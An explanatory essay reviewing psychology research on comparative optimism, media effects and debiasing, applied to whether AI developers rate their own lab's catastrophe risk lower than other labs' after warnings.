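# Why AI developers may accept field-wide risk but rate their own lab as safer

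## The two judgements and how to compare them

Several people at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, say publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of one such lab, Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research team on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them), put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported both figures. They describe the danger from AI as a whole, so someone can hold a figure like that and still believe that the danger lies mostly with other companies.

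The claim is that when AI developers hear a warning, they raise their estimate of the risk from AI in general but barely change their estimate for their own organisation's systems. That would matter because the releases they can delay and the safeguards they can tighten are mostly their own lab's. No known study has measured both judgements among lab staff before and after a warning, so the evidence is indirect and comes from people in comparable positions and from what the labs and their staff have said.

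*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers only the judgement about field-wide risk, as its survey didn't ask about any one company. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in which Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimated probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though these were people who had chosen to attend a public lecture. Of the ten attendees who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show much, but lab staff have presumably heard the arguments before too, so a warning may not change even their view of the field.

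### The field, a typical lab and one's own lab

Testing the claim requires three estimates from each person. Their field-wide estimate is the risk they assign to AI development by all developers together. Their own-lab estimate is the risk they assign to their employer's systems. Their typical-lab estimate is the risk they assign to one average other lab. The gap is the typical-lab estimate minus the own-lab estimate, so a positive gap means the person rates their own lab as safer.

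An employee's risk estimate for their own lab should be compared with their estimate for a typical lab, not for the whole field, because field-wide risk adds up across labs. Suppose five labs each carry an independent 3% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.97^5, or about 86%, so the chance that at least one causes it is about 14%. An employee who estimates 14% for the field and 3% for their own lab has not rated their lab as safer than the others, since the 11-point difference comes entirely from counting five labs instead of one.

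We can also calculate the risk per lab from a field-wide estimate. If a person's field-wide estimate is F, and they assume n equally risky and independent labs, the risk from each lab is 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n). With five labs, a field-wide risk of 10% means about 2.1% per lab, and 25% means about 5.6%. So a developer who said "10% for AI, 2% for my company" would be rating the company about as risky as the others. A developer who said "14% for the field, 1% for us" would be rating the company as safer, since the other four labs would need to average about 3.5% each. The the difference between the company and a typical other lab would then be about 2.5 percentage points, much less than the 13 points between the two stated figures.

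Real labs' risks are not independent. The labs train similar models by similar methods, so a flaw that defeats one lab's safeguards could well exist at the others. If each of the five labs has a 3% risk, the field-wide risk could be anywhere from 3%, if they would all fail together, to 15%, if no two could. Working out a person's typical-lab estimate from their field-wide one therefore requires knowing how much they think the labs' risks overlap. It is simpler to ask for the typical-lab estimate directly.

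All the estimates must also concern the same event. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low while giving his 10% figure for the future. These views are consistent because the systems he fears do not exist yet. Someone who sees no difference between the labs could similarly give a low figure for one lab's present models and a high figure for all labs' models over the next decade. The estimates must also assume the same conditions. Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed the answers up. An own-lab question without that condition would not be comparable with theirs.

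### Points, ratios and answer boxes

The claim is about how the two estimates change, and the comparison depends on the scale. Suppose a warning moves someone's field-wide estimate from 10% to 20% and their own-lab estimate from 2% to 4%. The field-wide estimate has risen by ten percentage points and the own-lab estimate by only two, so the person seems to have applied the warning mainly to other labs. As ratios, however, both estimates have doubled. The five-lab conversion favours the ratio here. A field-wide 10% corresponds to 2.1% per lab and a field-wide 20% to 4.4%, so this person's estimate for their own lab has moved almost exactly as much as their estimate for any other. The claim predicts that the own-lab estimate would instead have stayed at 2%, which is no change on either scale.

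The gap has the same weakness, because it is a difference in percentage points. If someone's estimate for a typical lab rises from 3% to 6% and their estimate for their own lab rises from 2% to 4%, the gap doubles from one point to two, but they still put their own lab's risk at two-thirds of the typical lab's. Price, Smith and Lench (2006), in *The Effect of Target Group Size on Risk Judgments and Comparative Optimism*, note that researchers could reasonably use the ratio of the two judgements but typically use the difference, so much of the published evidence is in points. A study of lab staff would need to state which measure it will use before collecting answers, because the same answers could otherwise be used to show that the gap had grown or that it had stayed the same.

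The answer form can also distort the results. Kestin and Soares offered seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", and they warn that a shift of one range could mean 5 points at the ends or 20 in the middle. These ranges were reasonable for a lecture audience whose average answer was around 50%, but they would work badly for own-lab estimates. Someone who moved from 2% to 4% would tick "under 5%" both times and appear not to have changed their estimate, while a colleague whose field-wide estimate went from 15% to 25% would register a change. The form would produce the claimed pattern by itself. Own-lab estimates need a scale with fine divisions near zero, or a blank space for a number.

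### What counts as unrealistic optimism

The claim attributes to developers what psychologists call unrealistic optimism, which means judging one's own risk as lower than the evidence, or a fair comparison with others, supports. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. Overall, they rated their chances as above average for good events and below average for bad ones. According to Klein's overview of the research, *Optimistic Bias*, most students thought they were less likely than others to divorce or develop a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home or live past 80. Most people in a group cannot be below the group's mean unless the distribution is highly skewed, so Weinstein could infer that the students as a group were mistaken without knowing how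 any of their lives would turn out.

Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013), in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, sorted three decades of such work into four types. The optimism is absolute when an estimate is rosier than some objective standard, and comparative when people overrate their position relative to others. Researchers can show either kind for an individual or only for a group. A student who expects an A and gets a C shows absolute optimism as an individual. A class whose predicted grades average higher than its actual grades shows it as a group, whatever any one member predicted. A heavy smoker who rates her risk of lung cancer below that of lighter smokers shows comparative optimism as an individual, other things being equal. Weinstein's students showed comparative optimism as a group, though many of them may have been right about themselves.

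A person can be optimistic about their risk relative to others without being optimistic about their absolute risk. In *What is unrealistic optimism?*, Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) describe a woman who believes she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but still overestimates her risk compared with the result of a medical risk calculator. A developer could similarly overestimate the risk from AI while rating their own lab too favourably against others, so a high estimate of field-wide risk doesn't rule out a biased comparison.

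Most of these types of optimism cannot be shown when nobody knows a lab's true risk. Health researchers can check an individual's answer against a "risk engine", a statistical model built from the records of large numbers of patients. AI labs have no equivalent because there is no set of past AI catastrophes to build one from, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, acknowledges that no "objective" probability of AI doom is available. Absolute optimism therefore cannot be shown, either in one person or in a group. Nor can individual comparative optimism, because that would require knowing how the developer's lab really compares with the others. Group comparative optimism can still be shown, because if staff across all the labs rate their own lab as safer than the typical one, they cannot all be right.

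A partial way round this is to measure how people revise their estimates. Jefferson and colleagues describe experiments in which people estimate their risk of some misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate their own risk again. People tend to revise more after good news than after bad, and a researcher can calculate this difference for one person without knowing that person's true risk. But to tell good news from bad, the researcher must know what the person thought the general rate was. Suppose John puts the general rate of heart attacks at 25% and his own risk at 35% because of his family history. Learning that the general rate is 30% is bad news for him because it is higher than he thought, even though it is lower than his estimate of his own risk. A researcher who had not first asked him about the general rate would mistake this for good news. Lab staff would likewise have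 to estimate the risk for a typical lab both before and after the warning. The method also requires telling them the true rate, which does not exist for AI catastrophe.

### One question or two

Researchers collect comparative judgements in two ways. With the direct method, respondents compare themselves with others in a single answer. In a typical example, students judge their chance of heart disease against that of the average student of the same age and sex, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). For a lab, the question would be "are you safer than average?" With the indirect method, respondents rate their own risk and the average person's risk separately, perhaps each from 0 to 100, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. The gap between risk estimates for a typical lab and for the respondent's own lab is an indirect measure.

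Klein notes that some studies find more bias with the direct question and others with the indirect one. Price, Pentecost and Voth (2002), in *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias*, found that the bias could grow or shrink as an event seemed more common, depending on the method. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, so the choice of method could easily determine the result.

The direct question has a worse defect for the claim about warnings, because a single answer cannot show which judgement moved. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* (Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, 2001) revisits two experiments in which students in different moods rated their own risks and the average student's risks separately. In both, happy students rated the average student's risk higher than students in a neutral mood did, but rated their own about the same.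 A direct question would have made this look like greater confidence in themselves. In one of the experiments, which was small, sad students rated both risks higher, with no net change in the difference, so a direct question might have shown no effect. A warning at an AI lab could work in either way, or it could lower staff's risk estimate for their own lab if they take it as a description of their competitors. Only separate ratings, reported separately, would distinguish these cases.

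People's judgements of their relative risk also depend on whom they compare themselves with. In one experiment, college students judged their own risk to be lower than the average student's but roughly equal to their closest friend's. Price and colleagues showed students photographs of groups of peers and asked about the risk to the average member. Students gave higher estimates for larger groups, although there is no reason for an average to depend on group size. A developer may likewise give a higher figure when asked about "AI companies in general" than when asked about a single named rival, which is a good reason to phrase the typical-lab question in terms of one lab.

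### What a gap across all the labs would prove

Even the group comparison can mislead. Suppose four labs carry a 1% risk each and a fifth carries 11%. For staff at any of the four safer labs, the other labs average 3.5%, so they are correct to rate their own lab 2.5 points safer. For staff at the fifth lab, the accurate gap is minus 10 points. Four labs in five would then truthfully call themselves safer than average, and counting them would wrongly suggest optimism. The five gaps in points, however, add up to zero, as they always do if every lab takes part, every lab counts equally and every estimate is correct. If a survey reached only the four safer labs, the gaps would not cancel, and the result would look like bias. Ratios do not cancel in this way, so points are better for testing for bias at a single moment, though ratios are better for measuring change.

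Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, raise this kind of objection to the whole literature. They imagine people who know their own future perfectly and who answer the usual direct question about lung cancer, which about 6% of the population will get. The 6% circle +3 and the other 94% circle only −1. The average is −0.76, which a researcher would read as optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. The scale doesn't extend far enough for the 6% to balance everyone else, and the distortion is worse for rarer events. When the same team ran five studies designed to control for such effects, they found no remaining optimism. Shepperd, Klein and colleagues had earlier taken a milder view of the methodological criticisms, arguing that they apply mainly to group comparative optimism and do less harm there than they might seem to. That is less reassuring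 for AI labs than for most health research, because group comparative optimism is the only type anyone could show in the labs' case.

Asking staff at every lab for two percentages would solve the problems of the short scale and the missing minority, but it wouldn't account for differences in what people know. Perceived control, meaning how far a person believes they or their organisation can prevent the harm, tends to go with larger gaps between the two judgements. This is usually taken to mean that people exaggerate their control, but Harris and colleagues point out that control also gives people real information. A non-smoker knows one way she differs from the average person, and an engineer who has tested her own lab's safeguards knows more about them than about any other lab's.

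The mistake may also lie in the judgement of other people. For this reason, Shepperd, Carroll and colleagues (2002) prefer the neutral term "comparative optimism" in *Exploring the Causes of Comparative Optimism*, and they cite a review which found that the error comes mainly from estimates of other people's risk. Suppose staff at all five labs answered 2% for their own lab and 4% for a typical one. Those answers cannot all be correct. Staff underestimate the risk at their own lab if the true figure is 4%, but if it is 2%, they are right about their own lab and overestimate the risk at the others.

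## News reports that changed estimates for society but not for oneself

Research on news coverage offers the nearest precedent for a warning that changes one risk estimate but not another. In the early 1980s, several studies found that people who watched more television about crime and violence were no more afraid of becoming victims, although the media did affect how much crime people thought there was. Tyler and Cook (1984) explained such results with the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that news changes beliefs about risk to society more than beliefs about risk to oneself. They tested it in three experiments on different topics. Media reports mainly changed participants' judgements of how common or important a problem was in society, and had much less effect on their judgements of their own risk.

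Wu and Li (2017), in *Effects of Mass Media Exposure and Social Network Site Involvement*, divide the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that people form separate judgements about society and about themselves, so one can change without the other. The second is that the media mostly affect the judgement about society. The first part could be true and the second false, for example if a film frightened someone about their own health without changing their view of the national figures. The claim about AI developers needs both parts to be true, so staff would have to keep their field-wide and own-lab estimates separate, and warnings would have to change mainly the field-wide one.

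The usual explanation is that people have little direct experience of society at large, so they rely on the media to learn how common a danger is. They can also judge their own risk from personal experience and what friends tell them. *The Influence of Communication on College Students’ Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19*, which compares students in China and the United States, adds that news often reports totals, such as a country's confirmed cases and deaths. Totals help people judge how common an infection is but may not make them feel more at risk.

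Leaving one's own estimate unchanged can be a mistake or a sensible response. Suppose a resident puts her own risk of burglary at 1% a year, half the average, because she has a good alarm. If the news then reports that burglaries have doubled, from 2 homes in 100 each year to 4, she should raise her estimate to 2%. But if all the extra burglaries happened in another district, 1% is still right. A researcher who knows only that the resident's estimate stayed the same cannot tell whether that was a mistake.

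Tyler and Cook's differential impact hypothesis holds that a report can also change people's view of their own risk if they identify with the problem as the report portrays it and see that it applies to them. The effect should be stronger in people who are more vulnerable to the danger. Consistent with this, Basil and Brown (1997) later found that people who identified more with a celebrity diagnosed with HIV saw a greater risk both to themselves and to society. But together, the impersonal and differential impact hypotheses can explain almost any result. Researchers can attribute unchanged personal estimates to impersonal impact and changed ones to the report seeming relevant. They can only test the hypotheses by stating beforehand which reports should affect which people's personal estimates.

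### Later tests

*Risk perception and the media* (Wahlberg and Sjoberg, 2000), a review of the research, concluded that the media are probably not a strong cause of people's beliefs about risk, especially risk to themselves, even among heavy media users. It also found that people change their view of general risk more easily than their view of personal risk. But if the media have only a weak effect on either judgement, a study could easily miss the effect on personal risk.

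Individual studies disagree about how the media and conversation affect risk judgements. Morton and Duck (2001) found, as the hypothesis predicts, that talking to others about skin cancer affected people's view of their own risk, while media exposure affected their view of the risk to society. Mazur and Hall (1990) studied radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in homes, and found that both the media and conversation were related to judgements about society. Coleman (1993) studied residents of New York State and found that the mass media had some effect on personal risk judgements too. In her study, conversation predicted people's view of the risk to society but not their view of their own risk, the reverse of what Morton and Duck found.

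Some of the disagreement may come from treating all media alike. Snyder and Rouse (1995), in *The Media Can Have More Than an Impersonal Impact*, separated news from entertainment in two surveys about AIDS. People who had seen more films and sitcoms about AIDS judged their own risk to be higher. Those exposed to more news may have judged it to be lower, though the data were not conclusive. If so, a study that combined news and entertainment could miss both effects because they cancel out.

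Custers and Van den Bulck (2013) found a similar split in how Flemish women saw their risk of crime. Women who watched more Flemish crime drama thought they were at greater risk, and women who watched more news thought they were at lower risk. American crime drama made no significant difference, perhaps because the women identified less with American characters. *From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors*, a study of the COVID-19 outbreak, cites research that supports this division between news and entertainment, but also a contrary study in which newspaper exposure strongly predicted people's perceptions of personal risk.

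Wu and Li tested the hypothesis with an online survey of 345 people about haze, the smoky air pollution common in Chinese cities. Respondents who followed haze more closely in the mass media saw a greater risk both to society and to themselves, but both links were weak. The regression coefficients were 0.10 for societal risk and 0.14 for personal risk, so an extra point on the five-point exposure scale went with only about a tenth of a point more perceived risk. The hypothesis predicts a stronger link with societal risk than with personal risk. The survey did not find this, and Wu and Li concluded that the hypothesis had failed in this case.

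Their questions may have contributed to that result. The personal items began "If I live in places affected by haze", so respondents had to assume they were exposed. Someone in a clean city could not answer that haze was a problem for other people. The ratings of risk to society also averaged 4.44 out of 5, which left heavy news users little room to score higher than anyone else. People who already worry about their lungs may seek out news about haze, which would produce a correlation even if the news had no effect on them. Experiments like Tyler and Cook's avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees the report.

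Wu and Li also measured vulnerability by combining local pollution levels with respondents' ratings of their own health. The link between media exposure and personal risk was stronger among more vulnerable people, as the differential impact hypothesis predicts. The interaction was statistically significant for personal risk (0.08) but not for risk to society (0.06). The two figures are so close that they are weak evidence that vulnerability matters more for personal judgements, and Wu and Li call for further tests.

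Wang (2018), in *The role of personal experience and media exposure*, studied how 572 US consumers judged the risk of global warming. Contrary to the hypothesis, neither news nor climate and science media predicted their judgements of the risk to society. Personal experience predicted their judgements of the risk both to society and to themselves.

The hypothesis therefore describes a tendency with many exceptions. It has held up best in the original experiments and in studies of televised crime and skin cancer, and less well for haze, which people see and breathe, and for AIDS when the subject came up in films and sitcoms. News stories may be a weak test of whether personal estimates can change at all, because journalists, unlike researchers running debiasing experiments, rarely try to correct readers' views of their own risk.

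The two judgements seem to go with different actions. Wu and Li asked respondents whether they would wear masks, install air purifiers, stay indoors and keep their windows closed in hazy weather. Perceived personal risk predicted these precautions (coefficient 0.46), but perceived risk to society did not significantly predict them (0.05). Wang found the opposite for public policy. People who saw a greater impersonal risk from global warming were more likely to support measures against it, but those who saw a greater personal risk were not. If lab staff behave similarly, a warning that raised only their field-wide estimate might lead them to support regulation of the industry without making them keener to delay their own lab's next release.

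### Public concern about AI

Members of the public also tend to worry more about AI's effects on society than about its effects on themselves. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the United States that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. About 55% expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, while 35% expressed high concern about its effects on their own lives. Individually, 43% were more concerned for society, 2.4% were more concerned for themselves, and 54% reported the same level of concern for both.

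Participants gave these answers at the start, so the figures cannot show that any news report or warning produced the difference. The difference is also not necessarily a bias. A worker who thinks his own job is as exposed to AI as the average job could still be more concerned about society, because millions of lost jobs are worse than one. Comparing oneself with society has the same flaw as comparing one lab with the whole field. A fair comparison would be with one average other person.

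The survey also included an experiment in which participants rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI, from misinformation to superintelligence. For each harm, 200 participants read a one-sentence definition, while the other 203 also read a longer description with examples. The longer text raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. Travis M. suggests that participants may already have had settled views, or may have been too concerned already for more detail to add much. But both groups read about all 16 harms, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a warning compared with no warning. The ratings also did not separate risk to oneself from risk to society.

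Participants answered the two general questions again at the end. This is close to the before-and-after design needed to test the claim about developers, but the published results do not include the change in either answer. Even with those figures, the survey could provide little evidence about people who build AI, because only ten participants called themselves experts and none of the questions concerned an employer.

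### Possible victims and possible causes

Studies of personal risk ask people about harm that might happen to them, while a developer's own-lab estimate concerns harm that their employer might cause. The two can differ greatly even for the same event. If AI killed everyone, it would kill the developers too, so a developer who sees a 10% chance of this happening in their lifetime must put their own chance of dying from AI at 10% or more. If a warning raised their estimate of extinction risk to 20%, they would contradict themselves by keeping their estimate of personal risk below 20%. But they could still consistently put the chance of their own lab causing extinction anywhere from zero to 20%, because another lab might be the cause.

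However, staff at different labs can hold estimates that cannot all be correct. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. Suppose five labs account for all the risk, and the staff at each put their own lab's risk at 2%. If they are all correct, the field-wide risk is at most 10%. If a warning then convinces everyone that the field-wide risk is 20%, but they keep their own-lab estimates at 2%, their estimates cannot all be correct, because the five labs' risks would need to average at least 4%.

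This argument holds only if at least one lab is to blame for each possible catastrophe. No single lab might be to blame for a catastrophe that arises only when several companies' systems interact. A developer who thinks this kind of catastrophe is likely could, without contradiction, give a high estimate for the field and a low one for every lab. Anyone surveying lab staff would have to specify how to count such cases.

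Drunk driving, one of the topics Tyler and Cook used, can illustrate how judging oneself as a victim differs from judging oneself as a cause. A driver who reads about fatal crashes could ask how likely a drunk driver is to hit her, or how likely she is to hit someone after drinking. The first risk depends mostly on strangers, but the second depends on her own conduct, so if she thinks the second is high, she has a reason to change her behavior. A developer who raises their own-lab estimate likewise gains a reason to delay a release or even resign. This could make them more reluctant to change it than most people are to change their view of their own health. But a driver who decides never to drink before driving has reduced the risk she poses, and a developer whose lab has responded to earlier warnings may similarly have a good reason to keep a low estimate.

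Developers also know their own lab first-hand but learn about other labs mainly from the news and those labs' publications. An engineer may therefore learn more about other labs than about her own from a news report about AI, and she could reasonably change her estimate for the typical lab more than the one for her own. But first-hand knowledge is not always reassuring. In Wang's survey, personal experience predicted how people rated both their own risk and the impersonal risk. Cho, Lee and Chung (2010) found that personal experience of online privacy problems narrowed the gap between the risk people saw for themselves and for society. An engineer who has watched a safeguard fail might well rate her lab as more dangerous than outsiders do.

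Experience, however, is a poor guide to the risk of rare catastrophes. A lab with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 95% chance of getting through five years without one (0.99^5 ≈ 0.95). With a 0.1% chance each year, it would have about a 99.5% chance. The two probabilities are so close that five years without a catastrophe would give staff very little evidence about whether the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%.

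How much a warning should change staff's risk estimate for their own lab also depends on what the warning is about. If one company left a model's files unprotected, staff elsewhere could reasonably keep their estimates for their own labs the same, because the news would mainly concern that company. If researchers found that a common training method made models deceptive, staff who knew that their lab used the method would have as much reason to raise their estimate for their own lab as for a typical one, unless they had already checked their models for the problem.

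## Experiments that tried to correct people's view of their own risk

Researchers have tried to correct people's view of their own risk through debiasing, which means any intervention intended to make a judgement less biased. They have explained risk factors, asked people to review their own behaviour, shown them how their peers behave, and taught them about bias. If people keep a low estimate of their own risk even after direct attempts to correct it, a general warning about AI probably won't much change how developers rate the risk from their own lab.

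Explaining risk factors to people has done little to reduce their optimism about their own risk. *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions* (Weinstein and Klein, 2002) describes studies from 1995 that tried to reduce this optimism by presenting information about risk factors in different ways. The optimism persisted, according to *Are Comparative Risk Judgments Consistent Across Time and Events* (Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega, 2003). A few earlier studies by other researchers showed that telling people about their susceptibility to a health problem could lead them to take more precautions. Others failed to change people's view of the risk, or changed it too little to affect what they did.

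Weinstein and Klein accept that optimism can protect people from anxiety about dangers they can do little about, but they think it may hinder people when a problem has not appeared yet and they can still control it. That describes a developer's situation fairly well, because the models that worry people most don't exist yet and the labs will decide how to build them.

Lists of risk factors may fail partly because people can accept that a factor applies to them and still think they are safer than others who share it. Shepperd, Helweg-Larsen and Ortega cite studies in which people who suntanned, smoked or had unprotected sex thought they were less likely to suffer the consequences than peers who did the same things. Weinstein (1987) found that people's judgements of their own risk were inconsistently related to their objective risk factors. Similarly, an engineer could agree that a training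 method is dangerous and know that her lab uses it, but believe that her lab uses it more carefully than the others do.

### Facts about oneself and facts about one's peers

Information about other people's precautions seems to work better. Weinstein (1983), in *Reducing unrealistic optimism about illness susceptibility*, divided 88 psychology students into three groups. Students who rated themselves on a list of risk factors became more optimistic about their relative risk. Those who saw where other students stood on the factors gave the most realistic estimates. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* (2021) describes the procedure differently. In its account, students listed their own factors and some then read other people's lists, but it reports the same benefit from learning about peers.

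The usual explanation is that people give themselves credit for their precautions and forget that others take them too. Suppose a student concludes that his risk of heart disease is half the average because he exercises and doesn't smoke. If he then learns that most of his classmates do the same, he loses most of his reason for thinking his risk is unusually low. An engineer might likewise think her lab is safer because it has a team that attacks each new model to find its weaknesses. Whether this makes her lab safer than a typical one depends on how many other labs have such a team and how good those teams are.

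Reviewing their own behavior can make people more optimistic about their own risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe an experiment in which Gerrard, Gibbons and Warner (1991) asked female Marines to estimate their risk of an unplanned pregnancy. Some first listed every occasion on which they had had sex and the contraception they had used. These Marines gave lower estimates for themselves than those who had not made a list, but the two groups gave similar estimates for other people. The researchers suggested that making the list had drawn attention mainly to the precautions the Marines had taken. The exercise also did not make their estimates more accurate, since they were too low compared with the pregnancy rate in a similar group of Marines.

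In a survey, asking lab employees to describe their lab's safeguards before they estimate its risk could lower their estimates. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite an earlier experiment by Weinstein in which participants became less optimistic when they concentrated on their own risky behaviour. Asking employees to list times a safeguard had failed might therefore raise their estimates.

Weinstein and Lachendro (1982) also reduced people's optimism by asking them to take the perspective of the person they were comparing themselves with. For a developer, this would mean imagining how an engineer at a rival lab sees that lab's precautions. But like Weinstein's 1983 experiment, theirs used a single question about relative risk, so it cannot show whether people raised their estimate of their own risk or lowered their estimate of the other person's.

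### Which estimate changed

To find out whether the gap between people's estimates of their own risk and of others' risk changes because of the first estimate or the second, Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd looked for studies that had asked for the two separately and reported them separately. They found few. Four of these studies varied how close respondents were to the person they compared themselves with. In three of the four, people gave higher risk estimates for more distant people, but their estimates for themselves stayed about the same. So if a developer saw a smaller difference in risk between her lab and a familiar rival than between her lab and an unfamiliar one, that would not mean she thought her own lab was any more dangerous.

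People can report a large gap between their own risk and others' mainly because they rate others' risk as high. Helweg-Larsen (1994) asked 48 American and 35 Danish students about their risk of unplanned pregnancy, sexually transmitted diseases and HIV. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Americans' average ratings were 12.6 for themselves and 47.0 for the average student, while the Danes' were 6.0 and 13.6. The American gap was more than four times as large, even though the Americans also rated their own risk higher than the Danes did, a difference that was only marginally significant. The two groups used birth control equally often, but the Americans gave a lower estimate of how often the average student used it. Similarly, staff who rate their own lab as much safer than others may think badly of the other labs, and they could still worry more about their own lab than staff elsewhere worry about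 theirs.

Price and colleagues, citing Rothman, Klein and Weinstein (1996), say that the error often lies in people's estimates of other people's risk. Correcting that error could make their estimates of their own risk less accurate. Suppose the true average risk of some illness is 10%, and a woman at average risk estimates 10% for herself and 25% for her peers. If she learns the true average, she should lower her estimate for her peers to 10% and leave her own alone. But some researchers think that people simply place themselves a set distance below the average person. If she did that, she might cut her own correct estimate to 4% to stay below her peers.

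Better information can also make people less careful. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites evidence that smokers overestimate the health risks of smoking, so telling them the true figures might lead some to smoke more. A lab that corrected its staff's exaggerated fears about competitors could make their comparisons more accurate without giving them a reason to delay a release.

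Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd think that an intervention may have little effect on behaviour if it changes only people's estimate of others' risk. They also say that people may act on how their own risk compares with others', in which case closing the gap between the two estimates would help whichever one changed. Some preliminary experiments support this second view. People led to believe that their risk of causing a car accident was above average were more likely to say they would wear seat belts, drive more slowly on the freeway and use public transport than people who believed it was below average. These experiments measured intentions, not driving, but they are unusually relevant to AI labs because they concerned a harm that participants might cause. Telling staff that their lab ranks below its competitors on safety might therefore influence them more than telling them that AI is dangerous.

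### Radon in the district and in one's own house

Radon levels differ from house to house, much as risk differs from one AI lab to another. A householder can learn from a district warning how common high levels are nearby, but she has to test her own house to learn its level. If 20% of houses in the district have high levels and she knows nothing that sets hers apart, she should put her risk at 20%. She might say 5% because she believes her house is well ventilated. She may be right, but a test would give her a much better estimate.

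Changing householders' beliefs about their radon risk does not necessarily persuade them to test for it. Weinstein and Klein list an experiment by Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts (1991) among the studies that shifted people's view of their own risk too little to produce a significant change in behavior. Mistaken beliefs could then persist, because householders who expect a good result may see no need to test and so never get the result that could correct them.

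Labs can test their models for dangerous behaviour, but a clear result should reassure a developer less than a clear radon test should reassure a householder. Suppose the householder puts the chance of high radon levels at 5%, the developer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, and neither test ever gives a false alarm. If the radon test detects 95% of houses with high levels, a clear result should lower the householder's estimate to about 0.3%. If the lab's test detects only 60% of dangerous models, a clear result should lower the developer's estimate to about 2%. Nobody knows the detection rate for the most serious dangers, so two developers could see the same clear result and reasonably disagree about how reassuring it is.

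### Training people to notice bias

Another approach is to teach people about bias in the hope that they will correct their own judgements. For AI labs, the most relevant target is the bias blind spot, the tendency to see less bias in oneself than in the average person. This resembles the way developers may see less risk in their own lab than in others.

*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) explains the blind spot by the different evidence people use: they look for their own bias by introspection but judge other people by their behaviour. Introspection shows them only the conclusions of their intuitive thinking, not the process that produced them. A developer who asks herself whether loyalty has distorted her view of her lab may therefore find no sign of it. When she considers a rival's staff, she sees only that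 they keep working on products she thinks are unsafe.

Morewedge and colleagues tested two kinds of training, with funding from the research agency of the US intelligence services. In their first experiment, 243 people in Pittsburgh either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. Both covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. The video defined the biases, showed acted examples and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour, made decisions along the way and got personal feedback after each level on how biased those decisions had been.

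Both methods reduced the blind spot, and the effect lasted. The average score was 0.98 standard deviations lower immediately after the game and still 0.89 lower two months later. The video lowered it by 0.49 both times. The effect on confirmation bias faded more, from 1.09 to 0.58 for the game and from 0.38 to 0.26 for the video. These are large effects for such short training, especially as early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success.

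Everyone in the experiment received some training, so it can't show how much scores would have changed without any. The researchers randomly assigned people to the game or the video, so the comparison is good evidence that the game worked better, though the game also took about twice as long. The blind spot measure also depends on what people say about themselves, and someone who has just learned that people wrongly think themselves less biased than others knows which answer will look modest. An employee could similarly leave a training session saying "I'm probably as biased as anyone" and still give the same estimate of their own lab's risk as before.

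Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested bias training on people whose job is to estimate catastrophic risks. They recruited 71 of the analysts who had contributed to an unnamed European country's national risk assessment, which covers dangers such as floods, terrorism and nuclear accidents. For comparison, they also recruited 118 students on risk-related master's courses. The analysts averaged almost 19 years' work experience and the students one. Both groups answered a questionnaire, heard a 15-minute lecture on bias, worked through a business exercise based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and answered a second questionnaire. 56 analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires. Those 56 made up more than half of the country's national risk analysts.

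The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students. The questions tested whether people looked for evidence that could prove a hypothesis wrong or only for evidence that would support it. The researchers had expected the analysts to do better only on questions about national risks, but the analysts also did better on unrelated topics. Training reduced confirmation bias by a similar amount in both groups but didn't eliminate it in either.

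The training reduced the blind spot by a small but statistically significant amount. On a scale from −6 to 6, where 0 means a person thinks they are as biased as everyone else, both groups scored around 1 or higher before and after. The analysts' blind spot was about as large as the students', even though 47% of the analysts already knew something about cognitive biases, compared with 10% of the students.

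The two studies can be compared by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that goes with the training after accounting for other factors. In the study of analysts and students, it was 11% for confirmation bias and 3% for the blind spot. Morewedge and colleagues' published figures imply about 43% and 39% immediately after training. Differences in the training may explain the gap, because the Challenger exercise illustrates confirmation bias, while the game also gave players feedback on their blind spot. The comparison doesn't show that experts resist this kind of training, because the participants and questionnaires differed too, and the students in the later study responded no better than the analysts.

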